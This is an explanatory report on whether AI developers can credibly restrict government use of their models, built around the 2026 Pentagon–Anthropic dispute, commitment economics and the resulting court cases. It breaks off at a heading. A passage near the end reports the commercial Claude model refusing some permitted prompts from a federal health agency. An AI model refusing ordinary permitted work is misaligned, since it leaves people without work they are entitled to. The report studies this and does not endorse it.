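# Can AI developers credibly limit how government customers use their models?

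## What does it mean to limit a government customer, and when is the limit credible?

Governments buy artificial intelligence from the same few companies that sell it to everyone else. In the United States these include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, which makes a model called Claude. Their main product is the large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and sift documents. Intelligence analysts and military planners have many uses for these abilities.

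A usage limit is a rule, set by an AI developer, that forbids customers from using its models in certain ways. When a private customer breaks one, the developer can close the account, which usually ends the dispute. A government can retaliate, because it regulates the developer, buys on a scale few other customers can match, and makes the law that both of them live under. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts after the company refused to drop two of its limits. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

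### Where a limit can sit

A developer can write a limit into its published usage policy, its contract with a particular customer, or the software around the model.

The limit most people have seen is the published policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company or inside somebody else's product. Anthropic bans them from using Claude to design weapons, run targeting software, or track people's movements or communications without consent. It monitors for violations and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. But a policy is weak as a promise because its author can rewrite it. Anthropic says it will revise the text as the technology and the risks change. It also keeps the right to agree different restrictions with government customers when it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

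In 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had made contractual exceptions to its public usage policy. These let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, while the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking stayed in force. So a contract can loosen the public policy as well as tighten it, and outsiders may never read the contract. A signed contract is firmer than a policy because neither side can change it alone. But the two sides can still agree to change it, and a government is unlikely to object when a developer offers to permit more.

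The safety stack is the technical layer, made up of training that makes the model refuse some requests, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden content) and monitoring. It works whether or not the customer agrees with it. OpenAI relied heavily on this layer when it signed a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said that it kept full discretion over its safety stack, and it criticised other developers for removing guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. But customers bargain over the stack too. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) described documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system that refused fewer requests.

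### Who runs the model

The value of these limits depends on whose machines the model runs on. In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model and the customer sends requests over a network. The developer can then inspect the traffic and can stop answering.

Many agencies buy through a cloud company instead, which runs the servers. In 2024 Anthropic put two Claude models on Amazon's cloud for government customers and in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) told customers that it would receive data on how much they used the model, but not their content. To check compliance, it had to ask the customer, who had to cooperate with "reasonable requests", so the limit relied mostly on the customer's honesty. Carahsoft, a reseller that supplies government agencies, passes on almost the same wording.

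Credible limits are harder still on classified networks. Anthropic built a separate family of models for them, described in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, and only people who work in classified environments can use these models. In April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, Anthropic cannot see what happens and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI describes its own classified deployment differently. It says that the model will run only in the cloud, that OpenAI will run and update the classifiers, and that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government. If both accounts are right, control of a model on a classified network depends on who operates the servers and the software around the model, not on the network's secrecy. Each company also had a reason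 to describe its control as it did, since Anthropic was answering the charge that it might meddle in military operations and OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal.

An integrator is a firm that builds the model into a larger product and sells that product. Claude first reached classified systems this way in late 2024, through a platform run by the data-analysis company Palantir. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside those systems. When an agency gets a model through an integrator, a limit has to pass through two agreements, one between developer and integrator and one between integrator and agency, and the developer is party to only the first.

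Finally, the government can run the model itself if it has the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model and remove its refusals. If the developer publishes the weights openly, its only remaining control is the licence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, allows security agencies to adapt open-source models or build their own.

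### "Any lawful use"

Instead of usage limits, the Pentagon prefers a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. In a January 2026 memorandum, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) reports that the order appeared in a strategy that promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism".

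There is a respectable argument for the clause. Voters choose the government, courts and Congress check it, and nobody elected the managers of an AI company. On this view, a supplier should not be able to veto something the law permits the army to do.

A usage limit matters mainly when it forbids something the law permits. If a use is already illegal, the limit adds little beyond another way to enforce the ban. A lawful-use clause therefore removes the limits that made a difference. The customer also writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. For example, the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and in June Trump gave the department 90 days to issue an update. If a contract only points to the law, its limits will change with those rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

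In a statement on the dispute, Anthropic accepted all lawful national security uses except two: fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Economists developed the idea using examples such as wage negotiations, floods and royal debts, but it also applies well to software contracts.

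Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can, paradoxically, gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him a total of over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason to refuse a higher price, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

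Schelling noted that the seller can find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet. A commitment of this kind works only if the person it is aimed at cannot undo it. A usage limit in a government contract appears to fail that test, because the developer makes the promise to the government, the same party that wants to be rid of it.

Developers mostly pledge their reputation instead. Schelling thought this a potent way to commit to a promise, and sometimes the only one, but it works only if people know both what the promiser said and what he then did. That makes it hard to use for promises about classified work. He also warned that if a limit is not defined exactly, both sides will find it convenient to conclude, at the moment of decision, that nobody has crossed it. A limit on "mass" surveillance invites this. His remedy was to tie the bargain to something people can observe, even if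 it is not the thing they care about, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure his effort. OpenAI's cloud-only rule looks like a stand-in of this sort. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, and it is easier to check where a model runs than what a commander does with its answers.

A promise can also fail without bad faith. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't build dams or levees there. But people expect that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once something has been invented, everyone except the inventor gains if the government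 lets them copy it freely, but a government that acted on this reasoning would soon see fewer inventions.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if at each date it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that such a policy is usually not the best one overall. What people do today depends on what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, today's behaviour is fixed, so the policymaker no longer takes that effect into account. The problem can arise even when the policymaker weighs the entire future correctly and no one's interests conflict. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even among identical households. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* draws the practical lesson that the public may stop believing announcements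 unless a binding rule prevents the policymaker from going back on them.

A developer that announces a usage limit is in the policymaker's position. Employees join and customers sign up partly because of the announcement. When the government later asks for an exception, those people have already acted, and granting it may well look like the reasonable choice at the time.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied a ruler whose subjects forced him out of this trap. The early Stuart kings of England were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent, paid the first year's interest and then refused to return the principal, which the lenders did not recover until 1628. A king has a reason to repay, since he will want to borrow again, but North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when it is most needed. A ruler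 at war, whose survival is in doubt, cares little about the next decade's loans. Medieval kings also tended to turn on their creditors when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to alter the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at pleasure. From 1694 its loans went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment if the Crown had stopped paying interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Over the following decades the interest rate fell, from 14 percent on the first long-term loans to 3 percent by the 1730s. It is hard to explain why lenders would lend so much more at much lower rates unless they believed the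 new promises. How widely this lesson applies is disputed. Vetoes protect nobody if the people who hold them want the promise broken, and Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more actors a veto helps only under some alignments of partisan interests.

Both failures that North and Weingast describe have a counterpart in military AI. The government fights wars, and it is looking for other suppliers. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors quickly, and each additional vendor makes it easier for the government to break with any one of them.

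### Two audiences with opposite worries

The public wants to know whether the developer will hold to its limits, while the government worries that the company will switch off a model in the middle of an operation that depends on it. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, block its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by selling through an integrator. Waivers can last a year at most. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, interprets this as a rule against vendors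 that keep limiting government use. Breaking Defense pointed out that the waiver could let the National Security Agency keep using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

It is very hard to reassure both the government customer and people worried about misuse. Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch should reassure a general but worry anyone who was counting on Anthropic to notice misuse. OpenAI's right to update its own classifiers should have the opposite effect. A developer could partly solve this problem by fixing its limits before delivery and giving up the power to tighten them afterwards. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, so the customer would at least know what it was getting. But nobody outside the government would then be monitoring how it used the model.

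The government's own promises deserve the same scrutiny. Trump declares in the memorandum that security agencies shall not use AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum ends with the usual disclaimer for such documents that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the United States. Schelling remarked that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise, because nobody will rely on a party they cannot take to court.

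### A simple model

Suppose the government demands that a developer drop a usage limit. If the developer yields, it suffers only if people find out. Let *d* be the chance of that, *R* the damage to its reputation and *L* any legal penalty. Yielding then costs *d*(*R* + *L*) on average. If the developer refuses, it loses the contract, worth *V*, and with probability *p* the government punishes it further, at a cost of *S*. The developer holds when

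*d*(*R* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *pS*

Take *V* = 200, *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 1,000, all money in millions of dollars. Refusing costs 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. Let *R* + *L* be 900. If discovery is certain, yielding costs 900 and the developer holds. If the chance of discovery is one half, yielding costs 450 and the developer gives in. Only the 200 is a real figure, the size in millions of the Anthropic contract that collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The other numbers are invented. Varying *d* and *p* gives a feel for what matters:

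| Chance of discovery (*d*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Cost of refusing | Cost of yielding | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 700 | 900 | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 700 | 450 | yields |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 450 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 900 | yields |

Without any threat of punishment, the developer keeps the limit if discovery is at least 22 percent likely. An even chance of punishment raises that threshold to 78 percent (700 divided by 900). If punishment is certain, the developer gives up the limit even when discovery is also certain.

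The invented numbers stand for real things. Developers do lose business, as Vincent (2026) showed in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, which reported the Pentagon's fast-tracked migration to other models. The blacklisting showed that the punishment is real too. Discovery is slow and expensive. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain. The government sets *V*, *p* and *S*, and its power to classify documents gives it a good deal of influence over *d*. The legal penalty *L* could offset this, but the customer will not sue a developer for being too obliging, so someone outside the contract has to impose the penalty.

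The Pentagon may also be more likely to carry out the punishment than the stakes of a single dispute would suggest. Schelling observed that a bargainer gains an advantage by pointing to other negotiations that a concession would prejudice. The Pentagon deals with several AI developers, which can see how it treats each of them. That gives it a reason to punish one even when doing so harms the Pentagon more than conceding the dispute would.

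The model leaves out conviction. Anthropic said it made its exceptions because current AI models are too unreliable to be trusted with fully autonomous weapons and because mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A company that believes this may refuse even if it loses money by doing so. Conviction also helps in bargaining because, as Schelling noted, a clever negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. But outsiders cannot inspect a company's convictions or be sure that its next chief executive will share them.

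### The comparison with official statistics

Governments have faced a version of this problem in the census for generations. A statistics office needs people to answer truthfully about their households, work and origins, even though police, tax collectors and armies would like to see the answers. So it promises that nobody will use the answers against them. In the United States, that promise rests on a law known as Title 13. As in the flood plain example, the government will be tempted to break its promise once it has the answers, and people who foresee that will lie or stay silent. The comparison is not exact, because a statistics office is part of the state and has no contract to lose. But it too has to refuse a more powerful part of government, often in wartime, and its long record includes both kept and broken promises, whereas military contracts for large language models go back only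 a few years.

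## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits?

The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's limits for about two years without treating them as a problem. The fullest account of how this changed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Most of the facts she set out were undisputed.

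### The contract and the new demand

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so the Pentagon had notice of both limits when it signed.

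That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage limits and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. Its military policy was already looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

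Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained how narrow he considered these bans in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those now used in Ukraine. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and objected only to mass domestic surveillance.

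Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei's arguments were mainly technical. He wrote in January that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

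Hegseth's January 9 instruction to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract made a compromise harder, because the demand on Anthropic was now department policy and every other supplier would see any exception. According to Defense One, the instruction meant in practice that a use of AI would need to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

### The raid in Venezuela

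On January 3, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

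The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether the model had been used in the raid, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

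These accounts are closer than they sound, because Anthropic's denial is compatible with someone asking a technical question that somebody else heard as a complaint. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relayed a milder version from The Wall Street Journal, in which an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval.

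The same episode, or one very like it, came up again in court, though the judges did not name the operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, while also calling that use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Judge Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about morality, the law or Claude's competence. Michael pointed to no attempt to stop the operation, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took the matter more seriously, saying that a dispute over whether the contractual bans covered an ongoing overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as it needed.

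Even by Michael's account, the military had stayed within the limits. The Pentagon was alarmed that someone had asked about its use of the model. That reaction is a problem for any usage limit on a classified network, where the developer cannot see what the customer does with the model. Asking is one of the few ways to find out whether anyone has broken the limits, and here the Pentagon treated a question as a reason to reconsider its supplier.

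After the reports about the raid, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic. The raid was probably not the only reason. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed the chance to pick a public fight.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not say the model was unsafe or insecure. But he said his many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply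 chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts that he considers necessary for national defence. It was an odd fit for this dispute because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. The two bans existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have complied by deleting a few lines. If the Pentagon had also wanted a model with different training, the government would have had to make Anthropic's engineers build one. It is still unclear whether the act covers either demand, since Hegseth blacklisted the company instead.

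Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. Some senators made the same complaint, according to the law firm Venable in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. They have a point, though an army can reasonably worry about a supplier because it depends on that supplier. The choice of remedies is harder to explain, since a designation would remove Claude from military systems and the Defense Production Act would keep it there.

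The Pentagon sent new contract language shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the language made almost no progress, because the supposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He repeated the offer of a smooth transition to another supplier.

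On the same day, Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Both sides therefore said they did not want the two uses in dispute.

### The orders of February and March

President Trump acted before the deadline, posting at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was not helpful during those months.

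A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "arrogance and betrayal" and said he was having it designated a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company from that moment. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Venable compared the ban with the one on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, but noted that Congress had explicitly authorised the Huawei ban. At a hearing on March 24, a government lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect of its own, S&P Global reported. Anthropic's lawyer replied that more than 13 million people had read it in the meantime.

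The formal designation followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252, a procurement law for the Pentagon's own sensitive systems, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers similar acts by "any person". According to Anthropic, the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

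On March 2, Michael signed the memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin found the email and the memorandum hard to reconcile. Michael may still have seen the designation as a bargaining tool, or he may have thought that an agreement on terms would remove the danger.

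The Pentagon and Anthropic did not reach an agreement. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Scientific American reported that Michael declared the talks over. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei apologised for an internal note that attacked OpenAI and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise".

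Civilian agencies moved faster than the military. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, suspended Claude on the evening of Trump's post, and the government's personnel office blocked it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute over surveillance and weapons.

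### How far the removal went

The Pentagon took about seven months to get rid of Claude. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a CBS News report that American forces had used the model in the war with Iran after Trump's order. On March 17, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The six-month phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude, even though its own leaders had just declared the software a danger to its systems.

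MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that the transition was about two-thirds complete by June. The 180 days ran out at the start of September. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, the Palantir system the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A week later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

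Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he gave no measurements. One US official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so this isn't good evidence that the replacements are worse.

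Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. Lin temporarily blocked the orders on March 26, which allowed civilian agencies to resume using them. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials across several agencies. White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency had started deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one arm of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones. But the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that in early September Michael insisted Anthropic remained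 a designated supply chain risk for the department and its contractors.

Given all this, it is hard to believe that the government as a whole thought Anthropic might sabotage its systems, though some officials may have. Agencies do not usually give their most sensitive security work to a company they suspect of sabotage.

### The Pentagon's case: a supplier should not have a veto

Whether Anthropic should have had its limits at all is a separate question from whether the government punished it fairly. Hegseth argued for a lawful-use clause on democratic grounds, writing that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the destiny of the armed forces and that Anthropic wanted to seize a veto over military operations.

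Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, put the argument more carefully. He said a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but it cannot build its product into the military's systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case.

The democratic part of this argument is strong. Most people would not want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles could be fired in. That principle doesn't obviously change when the product is software, or when the manufacturer's values are attractive, since a company with worse values could claim the same right.

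But a company's veto over how its product is used constrains the government only if the government has no alternative. In February that was nearly the case. Claude was the only large language model on the classified networks, and the senior official who spoke to Axios conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. By October the government had alternatives. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon could have fixed that by buying from more suppliers, without blacklisting anyone.

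Thayer's point about embedding also conflicts with the chronology. The bans were in Anthropic's policy from the beginning, before the military depended on Claude, and the Pentagon later asked to change the terms. A condition that seems harmless in a small trial can become serious when soldiers rely on the product every day. That is a fair reason to renegotiate, but it hardly means that Anthropic sprang the original condition on the military.

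The Pentagon worried that a limit might get in the way at a critical moment. The senior official told Axios that there was a large grey area around both bans, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual cases or if Claude might unexpectedly refuse. Michael said in court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, his alarm is easy to understand, because a commander under attack might have to wait for a software company to answer the phone. A flat ban would at least have been predictable. Anthropic presumably offered exceptions to be accommodating, but the offer made it look more like a participant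 in the chain of command.

Unexpected refusals are a real danger too, but they have little to do with the two bans. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions in the model had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Those refusals came from the model's safety measures. The military bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so deleting them would not have removed any trained refusals. Guarding against refusals requires testing the model before relying on it, which the Pentagon already does.

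### Anthropic's case: the law is behind and the models are not ready

Parnell said that mass surveillance is illegal. If so, a lawful-use clause would also rule it out, which would settle half of the dispute. But Amodei replied that much of what he would call mass surveillance is legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and can do this for millions of people. When combining such records was slow and expensive, there was little need for laws about it.

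Two civil liberties organisations, the ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, agreed with him about the gap. Their brief supporting Anthropic described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and argued that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI tools that search it. According to Axios, the Pentagon can already gather records such as social media posts and concealed carry permits.

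A defender of the Pentagon could argue that Congress should close the gap, and a statute would indeed be better than a company's terms of service. But until Congress acts, a lawful-use clause leaves the decision to the executive branch, which wants to use the data. The argument for deferring to elected officials is weaker when legislators have not considered the question. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's limit only until Congress acts, and only for Anthropic's own product.

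Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are not reliable enough to run them and that Anthropic would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The maker of a model knows more than its customer about how the model fails, but this seems to justify a warning more than a ban. The Pentagon also has reason to avoid weapons that shoot the wrong people, and it can test them against its own missions, which Anthropic cannot. Anthropic needs a ban only if it doubts that the Pentagon would heed the warning. Perhaps that doubt is warranted, since a department under pressure to move fast could well deploy something too early. But then the argument rests on distrust of the customer as well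 as on engineering, which makes it more political than Amodei's emails suggested.

Improvements in AI would also affect the two bans differently. If models become reliable enough, the stated objection to autonomous weapons largely disappears, though Amodei wants proper oversight as well. Better models make the surveillance problem worse because they can infer more from the same records. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons ban some day without contradicting its reasons for it, but would find it much harder to explain dropping the surveillance ban.

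Finally, Anthropic claimed the ordinary right of a seller to decline a sale. Hardly anyone contested this in principle, and Thayer granted it. Amodei and Lin both said the Pentagon was free to choose other contractors. If the two sides had parted in February, there would have been little left to argue about except whose judgement was better.

Hegseth threatened to do much more than end the Pentagon's business with Anthropic. Using the Defense Production Act would have denied Anthropic the right to decline, and the order to contractors would have punished it for using that right by cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the military bans. The Pentagon had good reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms, especially while it had no second supplier, but those reasons do not justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude. Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully,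 but the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under FASCSA in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

### What refusing cost

OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Losing those contracts was the smaller part of the financial cost to Anthropic. Its finance chief estimated that the designation could cut its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. If the full restrictions took effect, the company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

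Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for protection, so they are probably towards the high end, and Lin's injunction limited the damage. But some customers did leave, including a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, which switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten start-ups the firm backs had stopped using Claude for defence work and had begun replacing it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them.

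The feared punishment was perhaps ten times as large as the contract, so a company that looked only at the contract would have badly underestimated how much it could lose by refusing. Other suppliers can now see that risk. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, without findings or process.

Anthropic kept its two bans despite the consequences. The bans now restrain very little at the Pentagon because they apply only to Claude, which the department has stopped using. The department's classified work runs on other companies' models, and what it may do with them depends on the terms those companies accepted.

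## Do the courts protect a developer that refuses?

Two courts reached opposite conclusions when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. On March 9, 2026, five days after the Pentagon formally notified the company of the label, Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In August, the San Francisco court ruled that the government had violated the Constitution and the procurement law it relied on. In September, the Washington court found no violation of the Constitution or of a second procurement law.

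### Why there were two cases

The designation rests on two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. A company can contest a section 3252 exclusion in an ordinary district court. A company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the decision. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases to challenge what was essentially one decision.

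The two laws differ in a few words that turned out to matter a great deal:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of an agency |
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
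| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Advance warning to the supplier | Not required by the law itself | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |

Under either law, the official must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Both laws concern what goes into the government's own systems and contracts, and neither lets an official forbid a contractor from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

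### Judge Lin's rulings

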